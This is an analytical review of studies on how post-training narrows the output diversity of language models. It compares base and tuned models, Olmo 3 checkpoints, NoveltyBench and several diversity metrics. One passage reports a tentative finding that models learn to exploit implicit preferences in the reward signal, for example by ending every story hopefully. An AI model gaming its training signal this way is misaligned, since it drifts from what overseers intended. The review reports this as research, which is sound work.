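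## Base and instruction-tuned models compared on token entropy and embedding diversity

Developers often release both a base model and an instruction-tuned version, so researchers can compare the two without access to the training in between. Researchers usually find that tuning lowers token entropy. Their comparisons also cover stories and other open-ended writing, which the RLVR experiments mostly left out.

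### Whether low token entropy rules out varied meanings

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Each model wrote 100 continuations of up to 64 tokens for the prompt "Steve is the CEO of a startup company". Average token entropy, computed from the five most likely tokens at each position, was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 bits for the chat model. Mohammadi concluded that token-level variation is necessary but not sufficient for semantic diversity, and that the chat model's low token entropy made it "incapable of producing semantically diverse outputs".

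A model must vary its text to vary its meaning, because semantic entropy cannot exceed sequence entropy. But this limit applies to the total entropy of the output, and the chat model's 0.96 bits per token over 64 tokens comes to about 61 bits, equivalent to about 3 × 10^18 equally likely texts. The true figure is higher because the calculation includes only five tokens at each position. Eight equally likely stories would need only 3 bits, or 0.05 bits per token. The chat model had about 20 times as much, so its token entropy doesn't show that it was incapable of varied meanings.

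Mohammadi's other experiments are better evidence that the chat model had narrowed. When asked to invent 100 customers for a coffee machine, the chat model gave them only three nationalities, six of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types and ages between 28 and 35. The base model used all sixteen types and ages from under 10 to nearly 70. These differences in content would count as narrowing whatever the token entropy was.

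### Branching factor and canopy entropy

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe a model's uncertainty by its branching factor, the effective number of options per token. Imagine a tree that splits into B equally likely branches at each of N steps. It has B^N complete paths. Setting this equal to the effective number of outputs, exp(H), gives

B = exp(H/N).

The study gives each output equal weight in the average entropy per token, regardless of length. In its tests on Llama models, the base model's branching factor was typically two to five times the tuned model's. At the start of an answer, the gap could be as large as 12 versus 1.2.

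Output length can distort this comparison. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a model writes, in base and tuned models alike. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then usually fell again. Because of this decline, a model that writes longer answers tends to have a lower average, even if it is just as uncertain as another model at every position. Yang and colleagues also compared the models position by position, and the tuned models still had lower branching factors, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. They acknowledge that the branching factor cannot distinguish a choice of wording from a choice of meaning.

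Cheng and colleagues add a measure called canopy entropy, which is sequence entropy averaged over prompts without dividing by output length. It can therefore rise while the branching factor falls if outputs become longer.

### Three model families on four tasks

Cheng and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task, every model answered each of 100 prompts 100 times at a temperature of 1, drawing each token from the 100 most likely. The study compares finished models, so its results reflect everything the developers did between the two versions and can't show how much of a change came from reinforcement learning.

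The branching factor fell in all 12 pairs of models and tasks, by between 6% and 82%. Canopy entropy fell in 10 of them. The table gives the results for Gemma, with the base model's value first. The last column contains approximate average lengths, calculated from the published canopy entropy and generation perplexity.

| Task | Branching factor | Change | Canopy entropy (nats) | Change | Average length (tokens) |
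|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 8.68 → 2.17 | −75% | 692 → 925 | +34% | 330 → 1,160 |
| Sentence completion | 9.49 → 1.74 | −82% | 1,084 → 515 | −52% | 500 → 880 |
| Mathematics | 4.98 → 1.15 | −77% | 487 → 59 | −88% | 320 → 380 |
| Coding | 3.24 → 1.05 | −68% | 492 → 18 | −96% | 510 → 360 |

For stories, entropy per token fell by about 60%, but total entropy rose because the outputs became three and a half times as long. In mathematics and coding, output length changed much less, and both measures fell.

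The rise for stories does not hold across models. Qwen's canopy entropy on stories rose by 2%, which is within the margin of error, and Llama's fell by 59%. Gemma's rise also depends on how many tokens the models can draw from. When Cheng and colleagues raised the limit from the 100 most likely tokens to the 5,000 most likely, the increase shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 points. The higher limit increased the base model's entropy from 692 to 878 nats but barely changed the tuned model's.

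Prompting mattered even more. Without examples, base models often treated an instruction as a passage to continue. When one prompt asked for a creative solution to a student's problem balancing work and study, the Llama base model just added another question about what she should do. Such replies are short, which keeps canopy entropy low. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with five worked examples in each prompt. The base models then often went on to write more questions and answers, while the tuned models copied the short answers in the examples. Canopy entropy fell in all 12 comparisons, including by 46% for Gemma on stories.

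Neither measure shows whether Gemma's stories had more or fewer distinct plots. A longer story gives the model more chances to vary both the wording and the events, and a total of 925 nats is far more than any plausible variety of plots would produce.

### Whether longer outputs carry more information

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether a model's longer answers to a prompt have more entropy per token than its shorter ones. They calculated the correlation between length and entropy per token across the 100 answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Tuning raised this correlation in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For Qwen on coding, it rose from −0.41 to +0.61. They take this to mean that the extra text in a tuned model's longer answers remains informative, whereas a base model's longer answers become redundant.

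In mathematics and coding, mistakes could also explain a higher correlation. Yu and colleagues found that failed solutions have higher token entropy than successful ones. If a tuned model's failed solutions are also longer, its longest answers will have the most entropy per token without being more informative. Separating right answers from wrong ones would test this explanation, but Cheng and colleagues don't do so in their analysis.

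### Predicting embedding diversity from entropy

To connect entropy with meaning, Cheng and colleagues computed the average embedding distance between the 100 answers to each prompt, using an encoder called ModernBERT. With four tasks, 100 prompts per task and six models, this gave 2,400 values. They then fitted a regression, whose main part is

ln(D/(1−D)) = −0.900 + 0.688R − 0.325T + 1.323RT + other terms.

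D is the expected average distance, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. R is the average entropy per token, measured in standard deviations above or below its mean over the whole dataset. T is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. The other terms adjust for output length, task, prompt and model family.

The coefficient 0.688 is the slope for base models, so the odds D/(1−D) double when R rises by one standard deviation. For tuned models the slope is 0.688 + 1.323, or 2.011, so the same rise multiplies the odds by about 7.5. The coefficient −0.325 is the difference between tuned and base models at average entropy, where a tuned model's answers are slightly closer together than a base model's. This difference also varies with length, because the regression allows length to have a different effect in tuned models.

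The table shows the distances that these coefficients predict for sentence completion, with the length, prompt and family terms set to zero.

| Entropy per token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty into semantic diversity more efficiently. The steeper slope for tuned models does not establish this, because it also means that their diversity drops faster as entropy falls. With the other terms at zero, the regression lines for tuned and base models cross at an entropy a quarter of a standard deviation above average. Below that point, the regression predicts less diversity from a tuned model than from a base model with the same entropy.

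Based on the published branching factors, the crossing is at roughly 1.2 nats per token. The tuned models' averages on the four tasks range from 0.05 to 1.21 nats, and only Llama's stories reach the crossing. The length terms could shift this point, particularly for short outputs, but we can't conclude from the slope alone that tuned models get more diversity from the entropy they have.

### Saturation as another explanation

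The slopes might also differ because embedding distance levels off at high entropy. Answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, so their average distance may stop rising well before it reaches 1. The log-odds formula allows for a ceiling at 1 but not for a lower one.

Suppose base and tuned models both follow the same curve, D = 0.4(1 − e^−r), where D is the embedding distance and r is the entropy per token in nats. D can never exceed 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.6 nats, the distance rises from 0.07 to 0.18, and its log-odds rise by 1.04. Between 1.4 and 1.8 nats, the distance rises only from 0.30 to 0.33, and its log-odds by 0.15. If the tuned models were in the lower range and the base models in the higher one, fitting a straight line to the log-odds in each group would give a slope about seven times as steep for the tuned models, even though the same curve describes both groups.

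In nine of the 12 combinations of task and model family, the base model's average entropy per token was higher than any tuned model's. The regression therefore estimates the two slopes largely from different ranges of entropy.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the regression with several changes, shown in the table. The slopes in different rows have different scales, so the ratios are better for comparing rows.

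| Version of the analysis | Base slope | Tuned slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.688 | 2.011 | 2.9 |
| Drawing from the 5,000 most likely tokens | 0.562 | 2.059 | 3.7 |
| Five examples in each prompt | 0.115 | 0.598 | 5.2 |
| Same encoder, set up for clustering | 0.515 | 1.621 | 3.1 |
| A different encoder, E5-Mistral | 0.295 | 1.356 | 4.6 |
| Vendi score instead of average distance | 0.576 | 1.615 | 2.8 |
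| Semantic entropy instead of average distance | 0.659 | 1.104 | 1.7 |

Tuned models had the steeper slope in every version of the analysis, so the result doesn't depend on one encoder or one formula for diversity. But every version fits a straight line to entropy within each group, on the log-odds scale, so none can rule out saturation. Drawing from more tokens raised the base models' entropy further and made their slope shallower. Saturation would make the slope shallower, but so would additional rare tokens that mostly added noise. A better test would fit a curve, or compare base and tuned models only where their entropies overlap.

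For the semantic entropy version, Cheng and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge which pairs among 24 answers to each prompt were similar in meaning, without using embeddings. The tuned slope was only 1.7 times the base slope, which suggests that part of the difference in the main analysis came from the embeddings. But the researchers also changed the regression and used an earlier set of outputs, which may have helped reduce the ratio. This measure may saturate too, since 24 answers can give at most 3.18 nats.

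This version also separates two comparisons that the main analysis combines. The first compares models on the same prompt. Its slopes, 0.659 and 1.104, show that higher token entropy went with more varied meanings. The second compares prompts by their average token entropy across all six models. For base models, that average had no clear relation to semantic entropy. For tuned models, the slope was 0.546 lower, at about −0.83, so prompts with higher token entropy tended to have less varied answers after adjustment for task and length. The second comparison is less reliable because the judge may apply different standards to different prompts, but it gives no support for using token entropy to identify the prompts that a tuned model answers in the most varied ways.

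## Olmo 3 followed through each stage of post-training

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, releases its Olmo models with checkpoints from the intermediate stages of training. Researchers can use these to find which stage made the outputs more alike, which they couldn't do by comparing only the base and finished models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and scored the outputs with four diversity measures. By the embedding measure, most of the loss of diversity happened before reinforcement learning began. The four measures often gave conflicting results, especially on stories and on questions about values.

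### Three routes from one base model

Ai2 trained the same base model in three ways. The Think models write a chain of thought before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, on mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

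The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the data. Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples. Two teacher models wrote most of the responses. QwQ-32B handled mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 handled chat and safety. In the DPO stage, Think learned to prefer responses from Qwen3 32B to those from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The reinforcement learning stage used about 105,000 prompts for Think and 172,000 for Instruct, and another language model scored the chat answers.

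Ai2 trained Instruct on a broader mix of sources but started its SFT from the Think-SFT model, so the two routes are not fully separate.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, coding and story writing, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and drew only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. These settings can hide rare options. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the second token's probability to 2.5%, and the 95% limit then removes it.

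Karouzos and colleagues also tested the base model with its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1. Its embedding diversity was on average 11% lower with the shared settings, which use a temperature of 0.6, so the shared settings probably make the losses from post-training look slightly smaller than they are.

### Four measures of the same outputs

The lexical measure is expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). It counts the different n-grams in the 16 outputs and divides by the number expected if each had been a random draw from the vocabulary:

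EAD_n = U / (V(1 − (1 − 1/V)^T)).

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams and V is the size of the vocabulary. The final score averages the result over n-grams of one to five tokens. The adjustment is meant to correct for the effect of length on n-gram scores, but is fairly small at ordinary lengths. With 16 outputs of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the expected number of different n-grams is about 14,800 instead of 16,000.

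The embedding measure is the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 outputs. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings to calculate an effective number of dissimilar outputs, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent confirmation.

The entailment measure uses a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), which estimates how likely one sentence is to entail another, contradict it or do neither. The score is one minus the average of P(entailment) − P(contradiction) over all pairs of outputs. It is close to 0 when the outputs entail each other and close to 1 when they are logically unrelated. A score above 1 means they contradict each other more than they entail each other.

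The classifier was built for single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the first sentence of one output with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. This can exaggerate diversity. If two essays make the same points in the same order but one has an extra opening sentence, the classifier compares every later sentence with the wrong one and may find the essays unrelated.

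### Where embedding diversity fell

The table shows the embedding diversity that remained after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's. The average covers all 15 tasks, and the RL-Zero column averages the six models.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 38 | 34 | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 | 93 |
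| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 44 | 38 | 37 | 51 | 42 | 37 | 100 |
| Questions about values (PRISM) | 25 | 22 | 22 | 35 | 24 | 22 | 95 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 20 | 14 | 20 | 63 | 18 | 18 | 94 |
| Predicting code output (CRUXEval) | 40 | 32 | 38 | 91 | 28 | 26 | 103 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 36 | 30 | 30 | 61 | 82 | 45 | 95 |

Think lost 62 points at SFT and another 4 at DPO, then regained 4 during reinforcement learning. Instruct lost 38 points at SFT, 23 at DPO and 5 during reinforcement learning. The two finished models still had similar averages.

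Earlier studies also looked at individual stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured how each step of a typical pipeline changes a model's diversity. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k drops quickly during SFT and doesn't recover with reinforcement learning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* likewise links a loss of semantic diversity to SFT, and finds that the problem worsens in larger models.

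Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the models' SFT data. They argue that imitating two related teachers narrowed Think immediately and left little variety for DPO to remove, while Instruct's broader data left more. This is plausible, but the two routes also differ in their DPO data and in whether the model writes a chain of thought, and a comparison of only two routes can't separate these factors.

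Think-SFT had 38% of the base model's embedding diversity, and Instruct-SFT, which Ai2 trained from Think-SFT, had 62%. If Ai2 started from the released Think-SFT checkpoint, further SFT on different data increased diversity by 24 percentage points. This fits the view that data matters, but it also means that Instruct-SFT's 38-point loss relative to the base model combines a 62-point loss with a partial recovery.

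### Whether reinforcement learning was to blame

Reinforcement learning came last in Think and Instruct, and a model that has already lost two-thirds of its embedding diversity has less left for a later stage to remove. Their results therefore don't establish that reinforcement learning is harmless. RL-Zero is a better test because it started from the base model, and it kept 93% of the base model's embedding diversity.

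However, RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because it learned little on many of these tasks. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The RL-Zero models ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Reinforcement learning did make two of the RL-Zero models much more accurate, without making their outputs more alike overall. The model trained to follow instructions went from 44.7% to 59.7% on IFEval, while its embedding diversity on that benchmark rose from 0.349 to 0.397. The newer of the two code models went from 1.6% to 66.5% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, and its diversity rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439.

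The 93% average also hides differences between models. On CRUXEval, the instruction-following model had about twice the base model's diversity, which raised the RL-Zero average to 103%. The other five models averaged about 82%.

Reinforcement learning did reduce diversity in one part of the Instruct route. On GSM8K, Instruct's diversity rose to 82% of the base model's after DPO, then fell to 45% after reinforcement learning. Its correct answers also became more alike, so the fall wasn't just due to fewer mistakes.

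Ai2's reinforcement learning settings may have helped to preserve variety in Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 raised the upper clipping limit, used no KL penalty, and discarded groups of answers that all received the same reward. Jin and colleagues found that raising the clipping limit left a model with far more token entropy, and the agents in *RAGEN-2* did better with a filter that favoured varied rewards.

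### Token-level uncertainty at each stage

The study's four measures don't include token entropy, so it can't show whether entropy fell at the same stages as embedding diversity. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives some indication for the previous generation, OLMo-2, by measuring the branching factor, the effective number of options per token. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger reduction, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT.

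The 7-billion-parameter result resembles the pattern for Olmo 3's stories, where SFT also caused the largest fall in embedding diversity. The 13-billion-parameter result is a reason not to assume that one stage always matters most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also examined a different set of checkpoints, in which SFT caused the largest drop in token-level uncertainty and DPO and PPO caused similar further drops. PPO is a reinforcement learning method, so reinforcement learning did reduce uncertainty there.

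### More varied wording, more similar stories

The measures disagreed most on WritingPrompts, where models write a story from a short prompt, and on PRISM, which includes questions about values.

| Measure | Stories: base | Stories: Think | Stories: Instruct | Values: base | Values: Think | Values: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
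| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Entailment (NLI) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

The lexical measure more than tripled for Think's stories, while embedding distance fell by almost two-thirds. A model could produce this pattern by telling much the same story each time in different words. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even with training methods designed to preserve diversity, which supports the idea that stories can narrow in ways that wording doesn't reveal. It classes both embedding distance and lexical measures as surface-level metrics.

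Part of the lexical increase probably comes from repetition in the base model's stories, which base models tend to produce at low temperatures. A story that repeats the same paragraph several times adds many n-grams to the total but few new ones, so its score drops. With its recommended settings, the base model's lexical score on stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23. Think's score was more than double even the higher figure.

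This also complicates the link between token entropy and wording. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics runs, entropy and n-gram diversity rose and fell together. In stories, post-training raised n-gram diversity in Olmo 3 but reduced the branching factor in OLMo-2. No story experiment here measured both on the same outputs, but the contrast is a reason not to assume the mathematics result holds for stories.

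Think's stories remained logically distinct according to the entailment measure. This is weak evidence that the plots stayed varied, because scores on stories ranged only from 1.02 to 1.18 across all checkpoints. The measure matches sentences by position, so long texts with different structures would tend to score near 1 even if their plots were similar. It can detect a loss in some settings. On GSM8K, where solutions are more likely to follow the same order, Think's score fell from 1.08 to 0.70.

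On PRISM, Think's answers had become very close in embedding space, but their sentences still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues are unsure whether this reflects several points of view or incoherence. For example, one answer might oppose a policy and another support it, but the contradictions could also come from incidental claims in answers that reach the same conclusion.

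The researchers acknowledge that none of their measures can identify which viewpoints a model has lost. That would require classifying the position each answer takes. Embedding distance can miss the difference between "the policy is fair" and "the policy is unfair" because the two sentences share a topic and nearly all their words.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding diversity for all outputs and for correct outputs alone, on tasks whose answers a program can check. This let them separate the diversity lost because the model gave fewer wrong answers from the diversity lost among correct ones, which they counted as genuine narrowing.

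They report that genuine narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The table compares these figures with a simple calculation for the finished Instruct model, which divides the fall in diversity among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

| Task | All outputs: base → Instruct | Correct outputs: base → Instruct | Calculated genuine share | Reported genuine share |
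|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% (all mathematics) |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The same calculation gives between 54% and 66% on MBPP for all six Think and Instruct checkpoints, so the large difference isn't specific to this model. The reported figure may combine models or problems in another way, but the published diversity scores suggest that more than half of these models' loss of diversity on MBPP was narrowing among correct programs.

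The HumanEval result is unreliable for a different reason. In one table, the base model solved 14.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. In another, its average accuracy is 18%. Average accuracy can't exceed the share of problems solved at least once, so the two figures can't both be right if they cover the same problems with the same scoring. The base model had few correct programs from which to estimate diversity.

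Even where the figures are consistent, filtering by correctness changes which problems enter a model's average. Karouzos and colleagues needed at least two correct outputs on a problem to calculate a distance, so a weaker model's average comes mostly from problems it finds easy, while a stronger model's also includes harder ones. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would remove this difference.

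The Vendi score also tends to rise with the number of outputs, which biases the comparison. On GSM8K, the base model had an effective 1.7 kinds of correct answer, based on about 8.5 correct outputs out of 16, and Think had 1.3, based on about 15. The gap would probably be larger if both had the same number of correct outputs. These scores also measure how similar the texts are, whereas Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy.

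For programs, Karouzos and colleagues added a structural measure that breaks each program's syntax into small trees and calculates how many of them two programs share. Structural diversity among correct MBPP programs also fell, from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. The measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. During Instruct's DPO stage, structural diversity on MBPP rose from 0.68 to 0.78, while the distance measured by a code encoder fell from 0.18 to 0.12.

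Karouzos and colleagues link the variety of correct answers to the benefit of majority voting, which takes the most common final answer from several attempts. With 16 attempts, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4. Much of this difference is to be expected, since Think was already right 93% of the time.

Comparing models at equal accuracy is more useful. On a set of algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and Think without its chain of thought were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

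However, voting counts only final answers, so the variety of correct solutions makes no difference. If 40% of attempts give the right answer, it wins when the rest are spread over many wrong answers but loses when they all give the same wrong one. The RL-Zero model may have gained more because its mistakes were more varied, so the result doesn't show that varied correct solutions caused the benefit.

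### Answers without a chain of thought

Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity from Think's final answers alone, after removing its reasoning. A model could therefore solve a problem by several methods and still score as uniform if it always summarized the result the same way. This substantially limits the measure for a reasoning model, since most of the variety in its methods may be in the removed text.

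They also tested whether writing a chain of thought makes the final answers more alike. When they suppressed the chain of thought, Think's accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 51% to 20% on geometry problems. They report that answer-level diversity didn't change and conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's weights.

Their published scores support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where Think's average embedding diversity was 0.118 both with and without a chain of thought. On the three summarization tasks, however, removing the chain of thought raised diversity from 0.115 to 0.237, about two-thirds of the base model's level. The summaries also became worse. On XSum, a judge model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 96% of the time with a chain of thought and 74% without one. On another summarization task, the rate fell from 38% to 13%.

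## NoveltyBench and the disagreement between diversity metrics

Olmo 3's stories became more varied in wording and less varied in embedding space, but neither result shows whether a reader would gain anything from a second story. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by counting how many usefully different answers a model gives to the same prompt over ten attempts.

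### How the benchmark works

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out prompts that should have varied answers, and its choices matched the researchers' labels on 85 of 100 test prompts. Each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

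NoveltyBench counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names are the same answer. Semantic entropy's entailment test would count them as different, because neither text implies the other.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and fine-tuned a small language model on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the model agreed with the human label 79% of the time. A program then groups the ten answers much as for semantic entropy, but with the fine-tuned model in place of the entailment test. The distinct count is the number of groups.

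A second score, utility, adds quality:

U = ((1 − p) / (1 − p^k)) Σ_i p^(i−1) n_i u_i.

Here k is the number of answers, u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and n_i is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise. The quality scores come from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The patience p is the assumed chance that a user asks for another answer after seeing one, which is 0.8 in the benchmark.

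Suppose a model answers "Tell me a riddle" ten times. Answers 3 and 9 give the same riddle about a map, answer 6 gives one about a candle, and the other seven give the same riddle about an echo. Every answer has a quality of 8. The distinct count is 3, and only answers 1, 3 and 6 add utility, because each is the first to give its riddle. Their weights are 0.224, 0.143 and 0.073, which multiplied by the quality of 8 give a total utility of 3.5. The total would have been 4.4 if the map and candle riddles had first appeared in answers 2 and 3.

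A model that told the same perfect riddle ten times would score 2.2, while a model that told ten different riddles of quality 3 would score 3.0. The utility score therefore depends on an assumption about how much quality users would give up for variety.

### Small and large models

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, all from early 2025 or before. The table shows ten of them, starting with the highest distinct count.

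| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers, but not always. GPT-4o gave slightly more than GPT-4o mini, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama gave more than the 70-billion-parameter one, which belongs to a later release. The smallest Llama gave the most of all 20 models, but its answers were so poor that its utility was lower than the largest Llama's. Gemma-2-2B had the highest utility.

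The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of the 100 curated prompts. Their answers were more diverse than those of most of the models, even though the researchers all worked or studied at the same institution.

The models could give more varied answers when asked for a different one with the earlier answers still in the conversation. The distinct count therefore measures how much variety a model produces when each request starts a new conversation, which may be less than it can produce.

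Later work has used the same prompts with other measures, so its scores can't be added to the table. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model rate the diversity of ten ordinary samples on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 1.94, although NoveltyBench had found more than five distinct answers in ten samples from the same model. The later study sampled at a lower temperature, 0.7, which may explain part of the difference.

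### Errors in the classifier

A classifier that is 79% accurate on single pairs can distort a count that depends on many comparisons. If it had an independent 21% chance of error on each comparison, a model that gave one answer ten times in different words would average about 2.1 groups, and a model that gave ten different answers would average about 5.4.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.76 and the smallest Llama's 6.74 lie outside this range, so errors must be rarer on these models' typical answers, perhaps because near-copies and obvious differences are easier to judge than the labelled pairs were. Errors would still tend to move extreme scores towards the middle, and a gap as small as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is hard to interpret.

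The classifier is also a doubtful standard for judging other metrics. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) point out in *I've Seen How This Goes* that a metric that correlates with the classifier's labels may be accurate, or may just match another model's judgements.

### Labelled features of stories

NoveltyBench tested no base models, so it can't show whether size or post-training makes larger models less varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, type of world and imagery. The diversity score is the entropy of each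 feature's labels, averaged across the eight features.

Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, so post-training explains the decline better than size alone. The decline also appeared when the tuned models brainstormed ideas before writing. When the tuned models were asked to write several diverse stories in one context, Qwen's diversity still declined with size, while Llama's stayed roughly constant but well below that of the base models.

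The paper suggests that larger models fit the post-training data more closely and so copy its narrow range of content. In the paper's training experiments, models wrote less varied stories when they assigned higher probability to unseen post-training data, or when they were trained on more post-training examples.

An average over features doesn't show how the features combine. One model might write only two stories, equally often, that differ in all eight features, while another chooses independently between two equally likely options for each feature. Both have an average entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the first can produce two combinations and the second 256. The average also gives a change of name the same weight as a change of narrative structure, whereas NoveltyBench ignores changes of name.

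Some patterns can narrow without affecting any of these labels much. Emotional arcs and openings may be an example. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that they lost variety even under training meant to preserve it, and tentatively attributes the loss to implicit preferences in the training signal that the model learns to exploit. For example, if the reward slightly favours hopeful endings, training could make nearly every story end hopefully while settings and vocabulary stay varied. The published abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

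### Content encoders and style encoders

*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions, using one encoder for content and another for style.

| Measure | Content: people | Content: models | Style: people | Style: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Average distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
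| Graph entropy | 5,539.1 | 5,538.9 | 5,369.2 | 5,319.6 |

The human and model essays look almost equally varied with the content encoder. With the style encoder, the model essays have less than half the Vendi score of the human essays and about a quarter of the average distance. The encoders use different scales, so it is only meaningful to compare human and model essays using the same encoder.

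The close content scores are weak evidence that the models kept their variety of ideas. Each set contains one essay per question, so much of the content variety probably comes from the questions. A model that always wrote the same essay for a given question could still score highly across hundreds of questions. Style doesn't have to change with the question, so the gap in style is more likely to reflect the writers.

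The formula also affects how large the gap looks. Graph entropy, which did best in the benchmark of 21 measures, falls by only 0.9% on style, while average distance falls by 74%. Graph entropy adds up an entropy for each essay, based on its distances to the others. If every essay is linked to the other 825, the maximum is 826 × ln 825, or about 5,547. All four scores in the table are close to that maximum, so a small percentage change doesn't mean a small change in diversity.

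### N-grams, embeddings and model judges

Chen and colleagues tested a way to make outputs more varied. Their method finds ten system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and draws one at random for each response. They compared it with five other sampling methods on three models and four sets of tasks, and measured diversity with n-grams, embeddings and a model judge.

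The new method usually scored higher than ordinary sampling on all three measures, but the measures could conflict sharply in other comparisons. One such comparison was with verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several responses with their probabilities in a single output. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of creative writing tasks, verbalized sampling had higher embedding diversity and slightly higher n-gram diversity than the new method, but the judge gave it 1.86 out of 5 for diversity and the new method 4.12.

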